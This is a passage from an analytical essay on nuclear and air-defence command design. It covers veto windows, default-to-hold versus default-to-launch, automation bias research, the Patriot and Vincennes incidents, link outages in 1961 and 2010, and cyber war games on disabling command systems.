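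Long-range missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive, but estimates of how much of that time the president would have to decide vary widely. Knight-Boyle puts it at less than ten minutes. Brown and Lewis cite a maximum of 12 minutes in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. In a separate timeline, Lewis estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best once the attack is confirmed. The estimates depend on how long confirmation takes and how early the retaliatory missiles must launch. A 1975 report published by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

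This is still a default-to-hold system, because no missile launches if the president says nothing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, defenders of the arrangement point out that the United States has forces that would survive an attack and that nothing requires the president to launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a guide to a film about a single incoming missile, suggests that any sane president would probably wait to see what happened. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) distinguishes between having the option to launch on warning and having a policy of doing so.

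The deadline can still make a positive command almost as hurried as a veto. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, describing a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair calls this pressure "jamming" the president and says that nuclear exercises still include it. In the decision tree, jamming would raise e, the chance that a leader wrongly orders a launch, and so weaken the protection of default-to-hold.

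The two defaults still differ if the leader freezes, because hesitation releases the missiles only under default-to-launch. Brzezinski, who took the night-time calls in 1979, wrote that a sudden massive attack would put leaders under pressure "capable of inducing erratic behavior and hesitation". Erratic behaviour is dangerous in either design.

A very short veto window may also open after the president gives the order. Blair concludes that a termination order from Strategic Command to the crews would almost certainly arrive too late to stop a launch. The Pentagon sends the launch order straight to the crews, and Minuteman crews can complete their checklist in little more than a minute.

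### Supervised air defences

Air defences allow even less time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, names three that can fire without a human pulling the trigger for each shot: Patriot, the Aegis combat system on US warships, and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range.

The group says Aegis and Patriot give the crews who supervise them only a few seconds to step in. Designers of close-in guns can offer little more, because a missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers three kilometres in ten seconds.

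Windows this short make it hard to tell whether a human is on the loop or out of it. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, whose terms the group adopts, define a human as out of the loop if they cannot observe and correct the weapon in time. By that definition, a crew with a working veto button is out of the loop if the weapon always fires before anyone can press it.

A late veto can still be useful in air defence, where systems often engage one target after another. If a faulty system fired every ten seconds and its crew took a minute to stop it, the veto would come too late for about six shots but could prevent the rest. A late veto is much less useful for nuclear forces, because one order can release hundreds of missiles within minutes.

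### The five-second proposal

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The rule would exempt defences that have to act faster, such as systems that shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds, and Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. It would mainly cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time allows.

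Most of the evidence on how long a veto window must be comes from research on drivers who have to retake control of automated cars. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars they had seen on an overhead view of the road. People who saw longer clips made smaller errors in the number of cars. *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) says that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness of a situation.

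Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* concludes from research that people need at least about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. A five-second veto window would fall between the two. The group bases its upper limit on combat studies in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from foe.

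The driving studies are a reasonable guide to how quickly people take in a scene, but a weaker one to whether they can catch a machine's mistake, because a driver looks at the road itself while a weapon operator often sees only the machine's account of the target. The combat studies are even less relevant because they measured the harm from old information. Someone who spends ten seconds thinking about fresh data is in a different position from someone whose map is ten seconds out of date.

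Five seconds therefore gives an operator time to react but hardly any time to verify. The group's example is a naval officer whose screen shows a hostile boat with 94% confidence. In that time, the officer might notice that something looks wrong, but would struggle to find out whether the radio signal the machine detected came from the boat in the satellite image. In the invented model, even an operator with no fixed delay would have only an 8% chance of completing a veto in five seconds.

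The group accepts much of this objection. It calls the delay necessary but insufficient, and says operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. It says a Patriot operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado incident, and admits that a five-second rule would not have solved that problem. But it argues that training cannot help operators who have no time to use it. That argument supports having some minimum, but doesn't show that five seconds is enough.

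The exemptions could also cover some of the mistakes the rule is meant to catch, because the machine's classification of a target can determine whether a human gets time to question that classification. The Patriot system fired at a false missile track and its interceptor then hit the F-18, so an exemption for defence against incoming missiles would probably have covered that shot.

A minimum delay also doesn't determine whether a weapon launches or holds by default. A weapon that fires after five seconds unless someone objects is default-to-launch with a five-second veto window, while one that waits for approval that nobody can give in the first five seconds is default-to-hold. The group wants human approval to be the normal arrangement, but Congress would have to require that separately.

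### What a longer window costs

During a real attack, weapons stay exposed until the veto window closes. A longer window prevents more false launches, but it also gives the enemy more time to destroy the weapons and anyone hostile more time to block the veto.

The flight time of incoming missiles limits the veto window for missiles in silos. If assessment takes 3 minutes and the silo missiles need another 7 to launch and climb to high altitude, the window could last about 5 minutes against missiles that arrive from a nearby submarine in 15 minutes, or about 20 minutes against missiles that take half an hour. The hypothetical 300-second window would just fit the submarine case.

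If the danger grows gradually, a designer can calculate the best length. Let the chance of losing the response rise steadily from zero to certainty over a time L, and assume that people veto every false alarm they can and never veto a real one. With p, F and M again standing for the chance that an alarm is real and the costs of a false launch and a missed response, the window with the lowest expected cost is

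W = d + τ · ln[(1 − p) · F · L / (p · M · τ)]

provided the result lies between d and L. The table takes L as ten minutes and treats the two errors as equally harmful.

| Case | Best window |
|---|---|
| Nine false alarms for each real one, τ = 60 seconds | 290 seconds |
| 99 false alarms for each real one, τ = 60 seconds | 434 seconds |
| Nine false alarms for each real one, τ = 120 seconds | 477 seconds |

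Doubling the time operators need lengthens the required veto window more than making false alarms 11 times as common relative to real alarms does. In this model, designers would therefore gain more from measuring how long operators take than from refining their estimate of the threat.

A government can also gain time by starting the process earlier. Blair writes that Strategic Command now tries to do this, sometimes before anyone has confirmed an attack or even before a missile has taken off. As a result, presidents have received several warnings of ambiguous threats, whereas even the most serious Cold War alarms did not reach them. Under default-to-launch, starting earlier would cause more countdowns for false alarms, and each would need a successful veto.

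Another approach, known as de-alerting, is to make the weapons slower to fire. Proposals include covering silos with soil and storing warheads away from their missiles. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review rejected lower alert levels, fearing that in a crisis an adversary might attack before the weapons were ready again. Brown and Lewis take this objection seriously, because a president with de-alerted weapons might have to decide even earlier whether to begin preparing them. They propose that the president instead order the armed forces to plan on withholding retaliation for days or longer.

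Such a plan works only if enough weapons and communication links survive. Ford therefore recommends stronger command links and missile defences, which would reduce the temptation to fire early while leaving the forces able to respond just as quickly. Blair would eliminate the silo missiles and rely on submarines, which can wait for months. Either approach could allow a veto window of hours or days. It would also weaken the case for default-to-launch, because any surviving leaders would have time to order a launch.

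### Renewable holds and adjustable windows

A renewable hold lets operators pause the countdown for a set time, and extend the pause while they check the alarm, instead of having to either let the launch proceed or cancel it for good. Pausing should take less thought than cancelling. If operators needed an average of 10 seconds to decide to pause, on top of the same 20-second fixed delay, they would catch 98% of false alarms within a 60-second window. If they needed an average of 60 seconds to decide on a final veto, they would catch only 49%.

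A hold that must be renewed can fail at each renewal. If an operator renews successfully 99% of the time, the chance of completing ten renewals is about 90%. The rule for an expired hold therefore matters as much as the original default. If the countdown resumes, a lost connection can still cause a launch, but if the system returns to its normal state, one brief hold can block a justified response. The early Minuteman inhibit command fell between the two, because it stopped the countdown but left the squadron "cocked".

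The window could also lengthen automatically when sensors give conflicting readings. This rule would have given officers more time in November 1979, when NORAD's screens and radars showed different things. An alarm supported by both satellite and radar data would keep the shorter window.

Disagreement between the sensors is normal at the start of a real attack, however, because satellites detect a launch minutes before radars can. The rule would have to compare the sensors only once the radars should have detected any missiles. It would also have to distinguish a working radar that detects nothing from one that an enemy has destroyed, and set a maximum extension. Otherwise an attacker could delay retaliation indefinitely by disabling a single radar.

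## Automation bias in people who hold a veto or a trigger

A longer veto window helps only if people use the time to question the machine, and often they do not. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines two kinds of error it can cause. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine did not alert them.

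*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured both errors with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. The students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that signaled when to respond. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no alert for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six. The aid was still useful overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

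### How the errors map onto the defaults

Under default-to-hold, the danger is that the machine recommends a response to a false alarm and the operator quickly approves it, which is an error of commission. Under default-to-launch, a mistaken launch goes ahead if the operator does nothing. This failure is close to an error of omission, because the machine announces the launch but does not warn the operator that the alarm is false.

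People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The table shows what each failure leads to.

| What the operator does | Default-to-hold | Default-to-launch |
|---|---|---|
| Believes a false alarm | False launch if the operator gives the order | False launch if the operator stays silent |
| Pays no attention to a false alarm | Nothing fired | False launch |
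| Disbelieves a real alarm | Missed response if the operator stays silent | Missed response if the operator vetoes |
| Relies on a system that fails to detect a real attack | Missed response | Missed response, because no countdown starts |

In the earlier decision tree, automation bias raises e, the chance of wrongly ordering fire, and lowers v, the chance of vetoing a false alarm. Algorithm aversion lowers c, the chance of ordering a justified response, and raises w, the chance of wrongly vetoing one.

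### Management by consent and by exception

In default-to-hold designs, which engineers call management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. In default-to-launch designs with a veto, which they call management by exception, the machine acts unless a person objects.

An operator can consent to a machine's proposal without having checked it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each scenario, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out incorrectly. Pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They were most likely to miss the second kind of conflict when the automation did more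 than they expected.

Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next. Olson (1999) found in a doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that low trust in automation also contributed to missed conflicts. All the pilots worked under management by consent, so the experiment shows that consent can fail but does not test whether a veto would have worked better.

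Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared the two arrangements more directly. Twelve people, most of them Air Force officers or officers in training, each supervised four simulated drones on two half-hour missions, one with 7 changes of plan and the other with 13. In three versions of the system, the drones fired only on the operator's command. In a fourth, they armed and fired automatically unless the operator cancelled within 30 seconds of a notice.

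Operators sometimes received a message, with an audible alert, that a target had been removed from the mission, and they had to make sure that no drone fired at it. Operators with the veto correctly cancelled an action 13 times but failed to do so several times. Mitchell and colleagues suspect complacency, because these operators seemed to treat firing as the computer's job. Yet operators who had to command every shot without automated help fired at the largest number of wrong targets. They were overloaded and often had little time between the message and the planned shot.

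The difference between the four versions was not statistically significant, but with only three people using each version, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Workload had a clearer effect. Operators destroyed one wrong target in the slower missions and seven in the busier ones.

Operators with the veto had the best overall scores, which also counted correct strikes and damage to the drones. An earlier drone experiment by Ruff and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that people performed better under consent than under exception. In the 2005 experiment, however, the version closest to consent did worst, apparently because its display led operators to reorganise the whole schedule instead of dealing with the next few minutes. The display and workload can therefore matter as much as the default.

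A veto also forces its holder to decide when to step in. Someone who waits can learn more about whether the machine is wrong, but has less time left to stop it. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, studied this dilemma with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers.

### Experiments on target identification

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias in a military setting through a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative except in China and Russia, where they included only urban adults.

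Participants looked at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten test rounds. In each test round they had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, they received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

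The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. In a control condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little knowledge overestimate their competence. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

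In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
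|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all trials compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimates are the better guide to automation bias because they leave out trials in which the AI was right. They also account for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI and accuracy during practice. Adjusting for accuracy matters because the public did little better than chance during practice, and someone who is guessing may have good reason to take advice.

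The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret because the comparison seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Each person completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, which would produce about 1,560 trials for the public and 524 for the cadets. The comparison includes close to that many, 1,592 and 516.

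Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Military and AI training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited took part, and they took the survey three years after the public did.

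### From a survey to a launch decision

The task resembles a launch decision in that people had seconds to judge a possible threat and received advice that could be wrong. But participants looked at the aircraft before they received any advice, while a warning officer may see only the machine's account of the threat. Nobody would die if a participant made a mistake. Participants also had to keep or change an answer, so the experiment did not test what happens when someone does nothing. Kahn and colleagues say they could not measure errors of omission, which matter most under default-to-launch.

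The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, which is also unrealistic. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. In nuclear warning systems, by contrast, every alarm of an attack so far has been false. That experience could make officers better at rejecting false alarms but slower to believe a real one.

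The survey therefore cannot supply values for e or v. It does suggest that some groups defer to machines more than others, so results from the general public may not apply to trained officers.

### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot batteries shot down the Tornado and the F-18 in 2003, killing three people. In a third friendly-fire incident, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

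The CSET brief traces the bias partly to the Army's rules and training. Guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for combat. Critics said training relied on "rote drills" and neglected judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust in the system.

In some of the incidents, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Patriot was in semi-automatic rather than automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. Default-to-hold did not help because the operator was attentive enough to approve the shot but did not question the identification.

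The US Navy gave people a larger part in identifying targets with its similar system, Aegis. Several qualified sailors work on each identification and can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

Doubting the machine can be just as deadly when it is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend.

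This contrast shows that organisations can use similar machines differently, but not that the Navy's approach is safer. The two services faced different threats, and there were too few incidents to compare accident rates. The 1991 manual also came after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it cannot show how that crew was trained. In the semi-automatic Patriot cases and the *Vincennes* case, a human command led to the mistaken shot.

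### Time pressure and the preference for doing nothing

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, examine proposals to use AI to identify missile launches sooner. They argue that people would need extra time to check the AI's conclusion, especially if they could not see how the AI reached it. This could use up all the time saved by the faster warning. Under default-to-launch, shortening the veto window because the AI is faster would leave people even less time to check.

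Commanders can also create time pressure by rewarding quick approvals. Amoroso and colleagues cite an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Israel's use of AI in Gaza, in which an anonymous source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target the system had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues write in their cadet study that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. The source's account is therefore weak evidence of what happened, but it illustrates how a requirement for human approval could become a formality.

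Research on omission bias, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, has consistently found that people judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. Under default-to-hold, an officer who wants to avoid causing harm by acting would give no order. Under default-to-launch, the same officer might avoid a veto that could leave the country unable to respond to a real attack. Omission bias could therefore favour silence in both systems, which would lead to whichever outcome the designer set as the default.

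Fear of blame can add to this effect. Amoroso and colleagues argue that people expect more personal blame for a mistaken override than for following bad advice, because they can blame the AI for bad advice. Under default-to-launch, fear of blame and omission bias both discourage a veto. Under default-to-hold they conflict, because following the machine's advice to fire means giving an order. This is a psychological reason to expect more false launches under default-to-launch, even if people are equally willing to believe the machine under both designs.

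This argument is still conjecture. Most people would probably see a veto as preventing harm, since it stops a weapon. Officers whose only job is to stop mistaken launches might consider silence a failure of duty. Some people may also prefer to act when they are uncertain. Skitka considered this possibility because the flight aid's wrong instructions usually called for action when the gauges called for none, and students still followed most of them. But pressing a button in a simulator is very different from killing people, so these results cannot show which tendency would be stronger in a real launch decision.

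### Testing the remedies

Skitka tested measures milder than asking operators to justify their decisions. In the same flight simulation, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they must verify every instruction from the machine, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Adding a second crew member did not help either, although that person also had arithmetic problems to solve.

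Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The teaching did not reduce errors of omission, so it might help an operator with a veto less than one who has to approve each shot.

Forced justification goes further than a reminder because the operator must state the evidence before acting. It suits default-to-hold, where the system can block firing until the operator enters a reason. Under default-to-launch, the operator can allow a launch by doing nothing, without giving a reason. Requiring a reason for a veto would use up time and make false launches more likely.

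Independent sensors help only if people look at them. The students in the flight simulation had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed the aid's bad instructions. In a separate written exercise, Skitka told 70 students exactly how reliable an aircraft's computer and gauges were, then asked which they would believe when the two disagreed. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulation followed bad instructions because they failed to check the gauges, not because they saw the evidence and dismissed it.

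A display should show independent evidence next to the machine's recommendation, give both equal prominence, and clearly indicate how reliable each source is. Officers caught the false alarm of November 1979 by comparing it with direct sensor data. The case of the *Vincennes* crew shows that people under extreme stress can still misread correct information.

Training with planted errors would give operators practice at catching a machine's mistakes. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) recommends regular simulations of critical events to counter complacency. Lyell and Coiera's finding about highly accurate aids also supports planting errors, because an operator who regularly sees failures has less reason to assume the machine is right.

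Planted errors would be dangerous in a live nuclear warning system, however. The 1979 alarm began when a simulated attack reached a live display. Too many planted false alarms could also teach officers to dismiss a real warning. Simulators keep planted errors out of the live system, but people who know an alarm is an exercise may behave differently from those who think it is real.

Cowen and Williams also recommend management by consent over management by exception, unless there is almost no time to respond, because asking for approval keeps the operator involved. Olson and Sarter's pilots and the semi-automatic Patriot incidents show that people can still approve carelessly. The clearer benefit of requiring consent is that the system no longer fires when the operator fails to respond, which holds even if training doesn't make anyone more vigilant.

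### Control through design

Some critics think all these remedies rely too much on the last moment. In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that last-second human override cannot be the main safeguard against error, because operators under fire have little time, incomplete information and the usual human biases. Santoro wants senior officials to decide in advance how to balance missed threats against mistaken attacks, then build that balance into the system. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing and would not be expected to correct individual decisions.

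Santoro gives the example of a white van that might contain explosives or civilians. If soldiers can recognise a dangerous van from its movements and surroundings, a designer could in principle teach a machine to use the same clues. If the situation is too new for the machine, Santoro doubts that a frightened soldier with seconds to decide would do better.

Aircraft carrier launches are another example. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that F/A-18 pilots watch the catapult launch but must keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

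The experiments support Santoro's doubts about late overrides, but the argument applies less well to nuclear weapons. Navies launch aircraft constantly and can learn from the results, while nobody has data on how an automated system would perform in a nuclear attack. People can also spot a pattern of mistakes only if the system acts many times, and a single mistaken nuclear launch would be a catastrophe. Officers could still look for patterns in false alarms, as long as those alarms did not lead to launches.

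Santoro's case also assumes that the operator has no information beyond what the machine uses. Petrov and the officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had information that the faulty equipment did not use, which made their judgement useful.

Santoro's argument does not by itself favour either default, since the default is a design choice. But designers who expect last-second vetoes to be unreliable should not count on them to make default-to-launch safe. They could instead require several signs of attack before a countdown starts, or choose default-to-hold.

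## Lost and severed links, by accident and by attack

An operator who catches a machine's mistake still needs a working link to stop it, and links fail for ordinary reasons. On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska lost contact with the air defence headquarters in Colorado and with the new radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles. Either several separate lines had failed at once, or an attack had destroyed the sites at the other end.

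Officers had good reason to fear an attack. According to Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the radar stations were meant to alert both headquarters at least 15 minutes before Soviet missiles landed. An enemy could prevent that warning by destroying the stations first. SAC told its bomber crews to prepare for take-off. Within minutes it reached a bomber flying near the station at Thule in Greenland, learned that the station was intact, and stood the crews down.

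The fault was at a relay station in Black Forest, Colorado. All of SAC's lines ran through that station, though SAC had thought they were independent. According to a recollection quoted on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the station's transmitters were to blame, and SAC "scrambled all aircraft" and later billed AT&T for the fuel. In the usual account the crews waited on the ground, so "scrambled" is probably an exaggeration.

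### Fifty missiles in Wyoming

On 23 October 2010, a fault disrupted communication between launch crews and a squadron's 50 Minuteman III missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base. The squadron's five launch control centres took turns querying each missile about its condition. One centre "didn't wait to take its turn", an Air Force spokesman told Cronk, and began transmitting in the wrong time slot. The spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cause seemed to be a failed part. The magazine compared the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

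The crews took about 45 minutes to find and isolate the problem. They moved control of all 50 missiles to one centre, which normally controls ten, and soon had every centre but one back on the network. Security teams surveyed each launch site with cameras, and physically inspecting all the sites took several hours. The Air Force found no sign of sabotage. It said that communications had never failed completely, that the missiles could still have carried out a wartime order, and that similar faults had occurred at two other bases in the late 1990s.

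### What silence is evidence of

Neither outage involved an enemy. A machine that fired whenever its links went dead would have fired in 1961. In 2010, the result would have depended on how its designers had defined silence, because the line was full of signals. The machine would have treated the crews as lost if it required orderly queries, but not if it counted any signal as contact.

Perimeter's rule would have prevented a launch in both cases because it also requires nuclear explosions. Minuteman responds to silence more mildly, since missing its six-hourly prompt only lets the missiles receive an order from an aircraft.

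The 1961 alarm also shows how badly a mistaken belief about the links can distort the meaning of silence. Let s be the chance that an attack cuts every link on a given night, and f the chance that every link fails by accident. If all the links go dead, the chance that an attack is the cause is

s / (s + f)

Suppose s is one in a million and each of three links fails by accident one night in 1,000. If the links fail independently, all three fail together by accident one night in a billion, so the probability that silence means an attack is 99.9%. But if all three run through one relay station that fails one night in 1,000, that probability is only 0.1%.

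These numbers are invented, but the officers in 1961 faced this problem. They believed they were in the first case but were in the second. Every link goes dead in both cases, so examining the dead lines more closely would not have helped. They needed information that did not pass through Colorado, and they got it from the bomber near Thule. An automated system could have taken that step only if its designer had foreseen it.

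### Who gains from induced silence

An adversary can also cause the silence on purpose, which blocks the launch order in a default-to-hold design and the veto in a default-to-launch design. The invented figures from the earlier decision tree show the difference if an adversary ensures that nobody can be reached.

| Error | Before the link is cut | After |
|---|---|---|
| Default-to-hold: false launch, per false alarm | 1.9% | 0% |
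| Default-to-hold: missed response, per real attack | 55% | 100% |
| Default-to-launch: false launch, per false alarm | 14.5% | 100% |
| Default-to-launch: missed response, per real attack | 2.5% | 0% |

Cutting the link to a default-to-hold system stops the launch order from arriving, so the weapons stay unfired, whereas a default-to-launch system fires if a veto can't get through. Different adversaries therefore have reason to cut the links of different systems.

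| Actor | Default | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker planning a first strike | Hold | Kill the leaders or cut their links, because paralysis means no response |
| | Launch | Leave the leaders and links alone, because someone might still veto the response |
| Third party that wants a war | Hold | Little reason to cut links, since someone must still give an order |
| | Launch | Block the veto during a false alarm |
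| Enemy in a conventional war | Hold | Attack links that also serve ordinary forces, at the risk of seeming to prepare a first strike |
| | Launch | Avoid those links, if it can tell which ones they are |

The first row describes the fear behind most of the designs in the previous sections. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, writes that the hardest Cold War case was a cruise missile fired at Washington from a quiet submarine off the east coast, followed immediately by an attack on the American silos. Harvey, a former Pentagon official who worked on nuclear defence programmes, says that "we never adequately solved this problem", and contrasts it with a mass attack by Soviet land-based missiles, which would have given 30 minutes' warning. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that non-nuclear means of limiting a second strike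 may also create incentives for pre-emption.

The best argument for default-to-launch is that it removes the reward for decapitation. However, an attacker who expects an automatic response has more reason to disarm the force by attacking the sensors that start the response or the weapons that carry it out. Default-to-launch also deters decapitation only if the attacker knows about it, which is why critics could object to Perimeter's secrecy.

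A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. The *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes a similar scenario in which an anonymous actor interferes with American or Russian command systems and starts a chain of actions and reactions that neither government intended. The fact sheet also warns of false data in early warning systems and of attacks on communications.

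The third party's plan works under default-to-hold only if it deceives a leader into giving an order, but under default-to-launch it can work even if every officer sees through the deception, as long as none of them can deliver a veto. A weapon that fired on silence alone would be the most vulnerable, because the third party would not need a false alarm. Perimeter's rule would require nuclear explosions on Russian territory when the leadership had already activated the system.

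It is also impossible to tell from silence alone who caused it. An automatic response needs a target that someone chose beforehand, so a third party could cut the links and expect the response to hit that target. Before the 1968 changes, Project Furtherance called for a full strike on the Soviet Union as well, even if China alone had attacked.

The fact sheet includes a warning about the catalytic scenario but no evidence that anyone has tried it, and no known case confirms it. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that much of the writing on cyberattacks and nuclear war rests on unfounded assumptions about what such attacks can do and how leaders would react. Scholars of nuclear stability mostly expect cyberattacks to make nuclear use more likely, while those who study cyber operations find little evidence that they lead to escalation.

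Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a network is built. A central hub makes a command system efficient, but it also gives an attacker one valuable target and so encourages deliberate escalation. Links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces create a different danger, because an attack on one mission can look like an attack on the other. Harvey gives the example of AEHF, a type of American communications satellite. An enemy who disabled one to disrupt troops in a regional war would also damage nuclear communications.

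### War games with a cyber weapon

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game to test how people behave when they can silence an enemy's nuclear command system or fear that an enemy can silence theirs. The game involved 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% called themselves nuclear experts.

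Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 possible actions, and their members then answered surveys individually. No opposing team responded to their moves.

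The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably disable the neighbour's nuclear launch capability for an unknown time. The second had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour had the same weapon against them. The third had both, and the fourth had neither.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Launched a nuclear attack, second crisis |
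|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. If the groups were about equal in size, the 21% represents at most about six teams and the 11% about three, so the gap could easily be due to chance. No team without an exploit launched a nuclear attack, which is harder to attribute to chance.

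In the second crisis, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many players called the exploit less escalatory because it was covert and perhaps deniable. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 planned to use only the exploit, 19 planned to combine it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes, and four planned other attacks without it.

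These results support the first row of the table of incentives. Most players took the chance to paralyse an enemy that needed an order to fire. The game did not test the second row, because the exploit was described as stopping launches. Players might have been much more careful if cutting the links could have released the missiles.

Teams that were themselves vulnerable did not rush to fire first, although many theorists had predicted they would. In the groups with only a vulnerability, 60% of players in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own deterrent would work.

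But many vulnerable teams changed their default by giving launch authority to lower commanders or deciding to automate the launch. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would tell the neighbour that lower-level commanders had authority to retaliate against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. A third proposed to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

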